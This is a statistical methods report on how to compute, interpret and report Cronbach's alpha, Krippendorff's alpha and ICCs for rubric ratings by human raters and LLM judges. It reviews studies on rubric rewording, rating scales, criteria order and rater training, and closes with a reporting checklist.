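Some researchers report a judge's agreement with itself using coefficients that readers associate with a panel of raters or a set of rubric items. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The ICC was .748 for one run and .937 for the mean of five. The second figure follows from the first by the Spearman–Brown formula, with runs in place of raters, and does not reflect a second judge.

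*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) used McDonald's omega, which is related to Cronbach's alpha but allows some columns to reflect the common factor more strongly than others. Three small LLM judges each chose the best of five AI responses to each of 55 questions and repeated every choice 100 times, with each run treated as a column. At temperatures above zero, where sampling is random, omega ranged from .42 to .80.

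When the columns are runs, such a coefficient measures whether a judge's scores follow the same pattern each time. It does not measure whether scores on separate rubric items rise and fall together, which is what Cronbach's alpha usually measures. If an LLM judge scores ten items in a single run and happens to read the response favorably, all ten scores can rise. This increases Cronbach's alpha over items but lowers the consistency between runs.

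The coefficient also grows with the number of runs. Over 100 runs, an average correlation of .50 between two runs gives a value of .99, while a value of .70 would mean an average correlation of only about .02, which is close to random choice. The judges were probably more consistent than that. Omega requires numbers, but the letters A to E that identified the responses have no numerical order, and the researchers estimated a model with 100 columns from at most 55 rows. Their values are therefore a poor measure of how often the judges' choices changed between runs, and the usual cut-offs for Cronbach's alpha are not appropriate for them.

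At temperature zero, omega was exactly 1 for every judge because every run was a copy of the first. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty warn against taking this as evidence of reliability. An LLM judge that always chose the longest response would score 1 at any temperature.

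## Whether clearer rubrics, other scales or training bring raters together

Repeated ratings show whether a disagreement is stable, but not what would remove it. Researchers have tried changing the rubric's wording, the scale, the order of the criteria and the raters' training. The competing explanations of low agreement predict different results for these experiments.

### What a clearer rubric should change

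Two raters may disagree about completeness because one takes it to mean covering every part of the question and the other, giving plenty of detail. A rubric that defines the word should bring their ratings closer. If they disagree because they value different things, a definition should make no difference unless it requires one of them to adopt the other's standard.

Forcing raters to use one standard can raise agreement but make the scores worse. In the earlier example of four responses, Rater A scores only caution, Rater B scores only warmth, and Krippendorff's alpha is .13. Suppose the AI's users are also evenly split between the two priorities, so that their average scores match the raters' averages of 5, 3, 3 and 1. If the evaluator rewrites the rubric so that only caution counts, both raters give 5, 5, 1 and 1. Krippendorff's alpha rises to 1.00, but the correlation between the raters'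 average and the users' average falls from 1.00 to .71. Each rater's Cronbach's alpha is 1.00 under both rubrics.

An experiment therefore has to compare the raters with people outside the panel as well as with one another:

| Effect of the new rubric | Agreement among raters | Agreement with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| It settles a vague word as outsiders understand it | Rises | Rises |
| Raters keep their different standards | Stays the same | Stays the same |
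| It imposes one standard where outsiders hold several | Rises | May fall |

Reducing the halo effect does not necessarily raise agreement between raters. In the earlier worked example, halving the variance from private impressions lowers Cronbach's alpha from .96 to .92 but hardly raises single-item agreement, which stays below .05. If half of that variance instead came from an impression that all raters shared, Cronbach's alpha would stay at .96 and single-item agreement would rise to .33.

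### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

The most direct test is a preregistered experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026). Five LLM judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) scored news summaries, chatbot replies and medical conversations that already had human ratings.

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split the rubrics into 75 clauses. The judges applied each clause to a development sample, and the researchers counted how often pairs of judges disagreed. The editor then rewrote the most disputed clauses in each rubric, up to half of them and never more than five. It was given the disputed cases and the judges' reasons but no human ratings. Where the sample contained clear passes and failures, the researchers attached them as examples.

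The judges scored new material with six versions of the rubric: the original, the rewritten version, a plain list of the clauses, a general rewrite, a published judging prompt and a control. For the control, the editor rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest of the rubric. The control matters because almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement.

| | Original | Disputed clauses rewritten | Random clauses rewritten |
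|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: Krippendorff's alpha | .577 | .646 | .572 |
| Summaries: match with experts (Kendall's tau) | .501 | .494 | .516 |
| Chatbot replies: Krippendorff's alpha | .659 | .685 | .678 |
| Chatbot replies: match with annotators (Spearman) | .730 | .735 | .748 |
| Medical: Krippendorff's alpha | .375 | .362 | .359 |
| Medical: match with physicians (macro F1) | .681 | .659 | .665 |

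Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation compare rank orders, and macro F1 measures how well yes-or-no verdicts match. For these rows, the researchers combined the five judges' scores.

On the summaries, Krippendorff's alpha rose by .069 over the original (95 percent interval .046 to .092) and by .074 over the control. Neither of the other two datasets reached the researchers' minimum increase of .05. The medical test was weak because the edited clauses applied to only 15 percent of the verdicts.

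The choice of clauses clearly mattered for the summaries. Average agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose more among the three small judges from different companies (from .578 to .654) than among the Claude models (from .707 to .757). This happened even though the editor belongs to the same model family as three of the judges, which might have helped those three interpret the edits similarly.

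Agreement with the experts did not detectably change (−.007, with an interval from −.037 to .021), but this is limited evidence against the new rubric. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the rise in Krippendorff's alpha increases the reliability of the five judges' average only from about .87 to .90. If the edits had only removed random disagreement, agreement with the experts would have risen by about .01, which is within the interval.

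Rewriting disputed clauses led to a lower match with humans than the control, which rewrote random clauses, on all three datasets, though every interval included zero. For the summaries, the difference was −.022 and the interval's upper end was almost exactly zero. Han and Kim suggest that the editor may have interpreted ambiguous clauses differently from the human annotators. They recommend using judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses and human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

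### Adding examples and scoring criteria separately

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) edited rubrics, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B use them to score student essays and AI responses to instructions, and compared the results with scores from people who had used the original rubrics. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is unaffected by constant differences in strictness.

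For the AI responses, the judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether each one followed its instructions. Asking each question in a separate call instead of all together raised tau from .167 to .464 for GPT-4o and from .166 to .445 for Llama. When the judges answered all the questions at once, they leaned heavily toward "yes".

The benefit was less consistent on the essays. When Llama scored each criterion separately, its agreement with people improved significantly on 11 of the 13 criteria and did not fall significantly on any. GPT-4o's agreement improved on six criteria and fell on four.

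The researchers then added three scored examples and more context to the separate calls. This improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 essay criteria, in one case from .452 to .554. Llama improved significantly on two criteria and got worse on three. On the AI responses, the additions changed tau by at most .02 for either model. Examples therefore helped one judge on one task, which is too little to support a general rule that rubrics should include them.

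Huynh and colleagues attribute the advantage of separate calls to confirmation bias, in which an early opinion of a text affects the scores that follow. This resembles a halo effect, but the higher tau shows only closer agreement with people. It doesn't show that a judge's scores on different criteria became less correlated, which would mean lower internal consistency.

### Scales from 0 to 5, 10 and 100

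Even raters with the same opinion have to turn it into a number. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six LLMs to score 150 examples from six benchmarks on three scales, all of which allowed fractions. The coefficients are absolute-agreement ICCs, and the column for one person comes from the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Scale | Mean of 12 people | One person | Mean of six LLMs | People's mean against LLMs' mean |
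|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | .957 | .65 | .944 | .853 |
| 0 to 10 | .941 | .57 | .950 | .805 |
| 0 to 100 | .953 | .63 | .947 | .840 |

The 0-to-5 scale gave the best agreement among people and between people and LLMs, but not among the LLMs. The ICC for one person varies by .08 across the scales, though the figures for the panel of 12 are nearly the same.

The best scale depended on the task. People and LLMs agreed most on a 0 to 10 scale for open-ended chat questions, and on a 0 to 100 scale for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each benchmark had only 25 examples, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

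The task affected agreement far more than the scale did. On the 0-to-5 scale, the ICC for the mean of six LLMs was .969 for sentence similarity but .573 for summaries, which converts to .84 and .18 for a single LLM. Changing the numbers on the scale is unlikely to close a gap that large. The experiment did not measure internal consistency, because raters gave each example only one score.

### The order of the criteria

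If a first impression spreads from one criterion to the next, changing the order of the criteria should change the correlations between their scores. Kim (2020), in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, tested this with 11 newly trained raters and 30 ICNALE essays. The raters scored content, organization, vocabulary and language use from 1 to 7, seeing one criterion at a time and unable to go back. Each rater scored the essays three times, at least a week apart, once each with the criteria in standard, reverse and random order.

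Kim reports average correlations between criteria of .76, .79 and .74 respectively, and concludes that random order slightly reduced the halo effect. Kim appears to have averaged them with a transformation that gives extra weight to high correlations. The plain averages of the published correlations are .73, .78 and .73, so random order was no better than standard order. Cronbach's alpha, calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations, was between .91 and .93 in every order. Agreement between raters also hardly changed, with panel ICCs between .94 and .97.

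Random order did move the average scores for the four criteria further apart. Kim counts this as evidence of less halo, but it mainly shows that raters were harsher on some criteria than on others. A rater could be harsher on organization in every essay and still give scores that are perfectly correlated across the criteria.

A comparison with four experienced teachers is more informative. They had already rated the same essays, scoring only one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions. Kim had also chosen essays that were stronger on some criteria than on others.

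| | Four teachers | 11 new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between criteria | .39 | .73 to .78 |
| Cronbach's alpha | .72 | .91 to .93 |
| Consistency ICC for one rater | .53 to .63 | .59 to .75 |

The teachers had much lower internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) but only slightly lower agreement. The long gaps between criteria may have helped them judge each criterion separately, as may their experience, but the study can't separate the two effects.

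### Giving criteria different numbers of levels

The layout of a rubric can also produce scores that look like halo. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied the scores given to stories written by schoolchildren in Western Australia. The rubric had nine criteria, most of them scored from 0 to 7. About 55 percent of students received the same score on at least seven of the nine, and total scores clustered near 9, 18 and 27.

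The researchers first suspected that markers were repeating an overall impression. To test this, they had nine markers assess each story, each scoring only one criterion. The scores were still uniform, so one marker's impression could not be the main cause. They then removed overlapping descriptions, such as "two or more events in sequence" under one criterion and "two or more connected ideas" under another, but this helped only modestly.

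Finally, the testing program adopted a new rubric based on differences its developers could see in about 100 sample stories. It had three levels for paragraphing and seven for vocabulary. The peaks in the total scores disappeared and did not return in the next two years.

Some of this improvement is arithmetic, because when criteria have different maximum scores, a story of even quality no longer receives the same number on each, and totals are less likely to pile up at multiples of nine. The effect on internal consistency was smaller. The program's reliability index, which works much like Cronbach's alpha, fell from .96 with nine criteria to .94 with ten. If we treat it as Cronbach's alpha, the average correlation between criteria fell from about .73 to .61.

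Humphry and Heldsinger were investigating validity, and their before-and-after comparison does not show whether markers agreed more. But the uniform scores from nine separate markers suggest that agreement was already fairly good, since markers who ranked the stories in unrelated ways could not have produced them. The redesign therefore addressed a different problem from the one in the exercise-plan study, where the experts barely agreed.

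### Training raters

Psychologists have long tried to improve job-performance ratings through training. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed four kinds of training and their effects on halo, leniency, the accuracy of ratings and the accuracy of observation. Two of the four are especially relevant here:

- Rater error training warns people about mistakes such as halo and leniency.
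- Frame-of-reference training teaches them what good and poor performance look like on each dimension.

Error training tends to change the pattern of scores without making them more accurate. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) found that training significantly reduced halo in ratings of videotaped performances, though unevenly across two jobs, but did not improve accuracy. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Error training reduced halo but not leniency or inaccuracy. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient, but people who received both kinds of training rated less accurately than those who received accuracy training alone.

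A rater who has learned to avoid halo may spread out scores across criteria without knowing which scores should be lower. Cronbach's alpha then falls, but the scores come no closer to a correct answer or to another rater's scores.

Researchers proposed frame-of-reference training because error training had produced inconsistent results, according to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024). *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the 1994 review with more than four times as many studies and found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a later experiment, *Rater training*, criticizes earlier studies for weak control groups. Using a stricter control group, it found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy.

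These findings concern accuracy and halo rather than agreement, but training that brings raters close to a common target should also raise agreement. If two raters each score within half a point of the same target, their scores are at most one point apart. Training could also lower Cronbach's alpha if the target scores differ more across criteria than the raters' own scores did before training.

Raters are usually trained to match scores that experts have agreed on. That suits a task where the employer can define good performance. Training doesn't settle a dispute between experts, such as the psychiatrists who still disagreed after their calibration session, because someone has to choose whose standard to teach. When training succeeds, the raters may have misunderstood the criteria beforehand, or they may have given up a standard of their own.

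### Shared headings and surface features

Any panel of raters agrees partly because its members answer the same questions. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judge writing by two AI models. The average correlation between judges' scores was about .24 when each judge wrote its own rubric. It rose to about .62 when all three used the headings content, style, structure, language and creativity but still wrote their own criteria under them, and sharing a complete rubric added almost nothing more.

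The paper attributes 62 percent of the judges' agreement to this shared structure, apparently by dividing the increase of .38 by .62. That percentage depends heavily on the starting correlation. Elsewhere the paper reports correlations of .426 and .529 for what seems to be the same procedure with separate rubrics. Starting from those values, the headings would account for only about 23 percent of the agreement.

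Judges who write their own rubrics may be measuring different qualities, and giving them common headings is a legitimate way to make their scores comparable. Song and colleagues consider agreement that depends on headings artificial, but the result shows only that agreement depends on the rubric.

The researchers' better evidence is a pitch to investors for a private tutoring company in China. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. Neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021. The researchers then had each judge set out relevant knowledge and its own likely biases before writing a rubric. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's was 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9. Agreement fell because two of the judges had begun to account for the ban.

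Judges can easily agree on surface features such as headings, fluent sentences and a confident tone, because these are visible in the text. Noticing a legal obstacle, by contrast, requires outside knowledge that a judge may lack or fail to use. If all the judges reward polish, Krippendorff's alpha rises just as it would if they had all recognized good reasoning.

Comparisons with people fit this explanation. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), LLMs' scores under human-written rubrics correlated with people's scores at about .8 to .9 for conversations but below .3 for biomedical summaries. The LLMs matched people on qualities such as clarity and fluency but did poorly on factual criteria.

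The wider results are less conclusive. When judges used the knowledge-based procedure, the correlation between them fell by .14 to .22 across the two models' texts. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier agreement rested on surface features, but using separate rubrics would also lower agreement between judges. They had no human ratings to check whether the new scores were better.

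A rubric's wording can also lead raters to agree on a wrong answer. One of Han and Kim's medical criteria passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a trial before the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both wrongly passed an invented response that consisted entirely of requests for more information. Haiku recorded a pass after explaining that the response failed the criterion.

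## How to read and report the two statistics together

Each combination of the two coefficients supports some conclusions, but none proves that the scores are correct, because raters can agree on a wrong answer. The table applies when the evaluator calculated Cronbach's alpha for each rater, with items in the columns, and Krippendorff's alpha describes single ratings.

| Cronbach's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha | Supported | Not supported |
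|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A rater's total score sums up the items well, and another rater would give a similar total | The scores are correct, or the items measure different qualities |
| High | Near zero | Each rater scored the items alike, but the total depends on who did the rating | One response is better than another, or the raters were careless |
| Low | High | Raters agree, but the items vary separately, so item scores are more useful than a total | The rubric is faulty |
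| Low | Near zero | One rater's scores reveal little about a response | The responses are equally good |

A low Cronbach's alpha is not a problem when raters agree. Suppose one item gives a point for citing a source and another gives a point for staying under 200 words. If all four combinations of scores are equally common and every rater scores both items correctly, Cronbach's alpha is 0, but Krippendorff's alpha is 1.00 for each item. The evaluator should report the two items separately, because a total score of 1 could mean a long response with a source or a short one without.

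Many real values fall between the rows. A Krippendorff's alpha of .40 means single ratings contain weak but real information, and the average of six raters would have a reliability of .80.

### Rapport ratings with high values on both

*Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (Sakuramoto, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports high coefficients for both internal consistency and agreement between annotators. Three annotators watched videos of 97 customers talking with a small robot in a Japanese drugstore and rated how much rapport each customer seemed to feel with it, on eight items from 1 to 5. A human operator spoke through the robot, and the ratings concern the customers, so this is not a test of AI output. Cronbach's alpha was .95 for item scores averaged over the annotators. The paper reports an ICC(2,3) of .85 for the mean of the three annotators instead of Krippendorff's alpha.

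By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of .85 for the average of three annotators implies .65 for a single annotator, slightly below Krippendorff's lower cut-off of .667. The three-annotator averages, which the researchers used, are therefore more reliable than a single annotator's scores.

Two features of the study probably helped. The researchers and annotators agreed in advance on example behaviors for every item. The customers also behaved very differently. Some ignored the robot or walked away while it was talking, and others asked it questions and laughed. Their average scores ran from 1.38 to 4.88.

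Four of the eight items concern warmth toward the robot and four concern coordination with it. Cronbach's alpha was .93 and .92 for these halves and .95 overall, so the eight items could be measuring one quality or two that usually go together.

### Eight checks for a high Cronbach's alpha and a near-zero Krippendorff's alpha

When Cronbach's alpha is high but Krippendorff's alpha is low, the evaluator has to find out why the raters differ. The checks below start with looking for errors that take minutes to find and end with collecting new ratings.

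| Check | Result | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect row order, reversed scales and the distance function | Krippendorff's alpha jumps after a correction | An error in the data or the calculation |
| 2. Establish the rows and columns of Cronbach's alpha | The columns were raters, or the rows pooled all raters' forms | The high value may not describe individual raters |
| 3. Plot each rater's scores | Nearly all scores sit on one or two points | Restricted range |
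| 4. Compare the raters' means | The means are far apart | Strictness |
| 5. Correlate the raters' totals | High correlation | Strictness, or different use of the scale |
| | Correlation near zero | Disagreement over particular responses, or noise |
| 6. Compare item correlations within and between raters | High within, near zero between | Halo, different standards or overlapping items |
| 7. Estimate variance components | One component dominates | Whichever source that component represents |
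| 8. Have raters score a sample again | They repeat their scores | Stable standards |
| | Their scores change | Noise |

The four-response table at the start of the report looks suspicious at the first check. Rater B's scores are Rater A's moved up one row, with A's first score at the bottom, which is a pattern that a spreadsheet sorting error would produce. Realigning B's rows raises Krippendorff's alpha from .02 to 1.00, while Cronbach's alpha is .98 either way. The match could be a coincidence with only four responses, though hardly with 100, so the evaluator should compare the file with the original rating forms.

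B may also have reversed the scale when rating Response 4, taking 1 as the best score. If so, the recorded scores of 5, 4 and 5 should have been 1, 2 and 1. Correcting them would raise Krippendorff's alpha to .69 and leave B's Cronbach's alpha at .97. Forgetting to reverse-code one negatively worded item lowers Cronbach's alpha, so it can't explain a high value. The distance function makes little difference in this table, because Krippendorff's alpha is near or below zero with all three.

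Suppose the forms match the file and the raters meant what they wrote. The second check passes, because each rater's Cronbach's alpha uses responses as rows and items as columns. Restricted range does not explain the low agreement, because each rater's totals run from 3 to 14 on a scale from 3 to 15.

A plot of A's totals against B's would show Response 4 far from the other three. Checks 4 and 5 give very different results without it:

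| | All four responses | Without Response 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A's mean total | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Rater B's mean total | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Correlation between totals | −.12 | .96 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .02 | .58 |

B scored three of the responses 3 to 5 points lower than A and the fourth 11 points higher, so the gaps cancel and the means in the first column are equal. Someone who compared the means without looking at the plot would miss this and might conclude that neither rater is stricter. Three responses are too few to establish that B is strict, but they are a reason to check for strictness first. In a larger dataset, a high correlation between the raters' totals and a steady gap between them would point to strictness, which the Rasch model can correct.

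For the sixth check, two items on the same rater's form correlate at .94 on average. Different raters' scores on the same item correlate at −.13, and their scores on different items at −.11. So the items correlate positively only within each rater's own view of a response.

The variance components are consistent with this. An analysis of all 24 scores assigns about 91 percent of the variance to the combination of response and rater and 9 percent to the residual. The estimates for responses, strictness and the remaining components are zero or slightly negative, and analysts treat negative estimates as zero. A sorting error would produce the same 91 percent, so analysts have to inspect the file first.

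Only new ratings can show whether B's opinion of Response 4 is stable. After a few weeks, B should score it again among other responses, without seeing the earlier scores. A total near 3 would suggest that B's original scores were a slip, while a total near 14 would indicate a real difference of opinion, and the evaluator could then ask both raters for their reasons.

With more repeat ratings, the evaluator can also estimate how much of the disagreement is noise by comparing the squared differences between each rater's own repeat ratings with those between different raters, as in the ratings of similarity between AI responses.

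### Claims about systems, single responses and training labels

An evaluator can still rank AI systems when Krippendorff's alpha is near zero. If the same people rated two systems and the interval around the difference in scores excludes zero, the evaluator can say that one system scored higher than the other with these raters.

A claim about how other raters would rank the systems needs more support. The simplest check is to calculate the difference between the systems separately for each rater. If each of three raters were equally likely to prefer either system, all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time. With six raters, that would happen only 3 percent of the time. A panel of three can therefore show which system its own members preferred, but even a unanimous preference is weak evidence of what others in their profession would prefer.

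Scores for single responses need a margin of error. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula for the standard error of measurement:

Standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

The rapport averages had a standard deviation of .80 and a reliability of .85, so their standard error is .31 points, and a 95 percent interval extends about .6 points either way. A single annotator's score has a standard error of .54 points, and its interval extends just over 1 point either way. A new panel could easily reverse the order of two customers whose averages differ by half a point.

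The margin is much larger when agreement is near zero. The experts' scores for ChatGPT's scoliosis answers had a standard deviation of .86 and a Krippendorff's alpha of .015, which gives a standard error of .85, so almost all of the spread counts as error. An evaluator can then report that one of nine experts considered an answer poor, but can't present that as a finding about the answer's quality.

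Developers who train a model on such ratings can say that the labels record what these raters thought, but not that each label is correct. Labels with low agreement can still be useful, and James cites work that warns against treating human agreement as a ceiling on a trained model's performance. Developers should assign responses to raters at random and keep the raters' identities in the dataset, so they can check whether the model has learned one rater's habits. James also recommends keeping the full distribution of labels for each response when the task is subjective.

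Low agreement between raters is a bigger problem when the labels are used for testing. If the one-rater ICC is .05, as in the exercise study, a model that predicted the shared part of the scores perfectly would correlate with a single expert's scores at only about .22, the square root of .05. A developer who sees a correlation of .20 might therefore reject a model that predicts the shared part almost perfectly.

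### Mislabeled coefficients in print

Readers cannot apply any of this if a report confuses the two coefficients. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) is an example. Four oncologists rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how well treatment recommendations from four AI models matched a hospital tumor board's decisions for 151 patients. They also rated the recommendations on five criteria, including clarity and coverage.

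Babic and colleagues report an AC2 of .704, a Krippendorff's alpha of .633 and a Cronbach's alpha of .76. They write that the Krippendorff's alpha "indicated acceptable internal consistency", but it measures agreement between the oncologists. It is also below Krippendorff's lower cut-off, and the top of its 95 percent interval (.604 to .669) barely reaches that cut-off.

The Cronbach's alpha is harder to interpret because the article does not give the rows and columns used to calculate it. If the columns were the four oncologists and both statistics used the same scores, a Krippendorff's alpha of .633 would imply a Cronbach's alpha of at least about .87. The reported value is only .76, so the columns were probably something else, such as the five criteria or the four models.

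Babic and colleagues also infer from the three coefficients that inconsistent raters are unlikely to explain the differences between models. With 604 ratings for each model, random inconsistency is unlikely to explain the gap between ChatGPT-5 Thinking (3.30) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (3.04). But the coefficients do not show whether all four oncologists preferred the same model. The article's plots of each oncologist's scores are better evidence on that question.

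James makes a subtler mistake by tying Cronbach's alpha to a one-way ICC. Alpha equals the two-way consistency ICC for the mean of the raters, which McGraw and Wong (1996) label ICC(C,k) in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*. The *icc* entry in the Stata manual and *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* both give this equivalence.

The algebra is short. Let B be the mean square between responses, which is k times the variance of the response means, and let E be the mean square left over after removing differences between responses and between raters. With k raters in the columns, the variance of the row totals is k × B, and the column variances add up to B + (k − 1) × E. Putting these into the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives:

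k / (k − 1) × (1 − (B + (k − 1) × E) / (k × B)) = (B − E) / B

The right-hand side is the Stata manual's formula for ICC(C,k). The one-way version is (B − W) / B, where W also includes differences in the raters' strictness.

These differences can be large. In the manual's example, four judges rate six targets. B is 11.03 times E but only 1.79 times W, so the consistency ICC for the mean is .91 and the one-way ICC for the mean is .44. The absolute-agreement ICC for one judge is .29. Someone who followed James and read a Cronbach's alpha of .91 as a one-way ICC would wrongly conclude that the judges gave similar scores.

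In a study of AI-written popular science in *CWF*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2026) label both statistics correctly. Ninety children, teenagers and adults each read articles from six AI systems and rated each system's article on 40 questions, from 0 to 5. For ratings of how well the articles suited their readers overall, ordinal Krippendorff's alpha was .812 (95 percent interval .779 to .841), ICC(2,k) was .977 and Cronbach's alpha was .948. Fu and colleagues state that they used Cronbach's alpha "for internal consistency rather than inter-rater agreement".

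Nine of the 40 questions were negatively worded, and the researchers reversed those scores before the analysis. A reader who gave the same answer to every question would therefore have lowered Cronbach's alpha instead of raising it. The researchers also excluded such readers and anyone who finished in less than a third of the median time for their age group.

The article does not state how many readers k stands for, but the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 10. That fits 30 readers per age group split across three subject areas.

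The size of the agreement coefficients is more puzzling. Fu and colleagues also report r_wg, an index of how closely scores for the same material cluster. Its mean of .794 implies a variance of about .60 among readers' scores for the same material. With that variance, Krippendorff's alpha could reach .81 only if average scores for different combinations of age group, subject area and system had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Yet the published averages for each age group and system all lie between 3.25 and 3.99, with a standard deviation of .25. Only very large differences between subject areas, which these averages combine, could explain this discrepancy. Correct labels make the problem noticeable, but resolving it would require the distribution of scores.

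### A reporting checklist

A report on rubric ratings should give:

- the numbers of responses, raters and items, and how many raters scored each response
- whether the same raters scored everything
- the full name and version of each coefficient, including the distance function for Krippendorff's alpha and the model for an ICC
- the rows and columns of Cronbach's alpha, with a separate value for each rater
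- agreement for each item as well as for the total score
- the single-rater value and the mean-of-raters value, with the number of raters in the mean
- a 95 percent interval for every coefficient
- each rater's mean, standard deviation and share of scores at each point of the scale
- the training that raters received, and whether they discussed scores before the calculation
- the rules for excluding raters or ratings, and the results without those exclusions
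- any repeat ratings, and the individual scores with anonymous rater labels

Intervals matter most in small studies. The ICC of .29 for one judge in the Stata manual has a 95 percent interval from .02 to .76, a range from almost no agreement to good agreement. The method used to compute the interval should also account for responses that come from the same group. The 97 customers in the rapport study came from 62 conversations, so resampling whole conversations would give a more accurate interval than resampling individual customers.

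A report needs more detail when some raters don't score every response. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that earlier guidelines do not cover studies in which the set of raters partly changes from one subject to the next. Many AI evaluations have this design. Software can also drop data without the evaluator noticing. For a two-way model, Stata's intraclass correlation command drops every response that any of the raters left unscored. The report should therefore give the number of responses used in each calculation.

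For the exercise plans, the main results would fit in a few sentences:

> Three experts each scored all 45 plans on ten items. Cronbach's alpha for each expert, with plans as rows and items as columns, was .92 to .94. The absolute-agreement ICC for the total score was .05 for a single expert's score (95% interval −.09 to .24) and .14 for the mean of three (−.35 to .48). Each expert gave each plan similar scores across the ten items, but the panel's scores do not show which plans were better.
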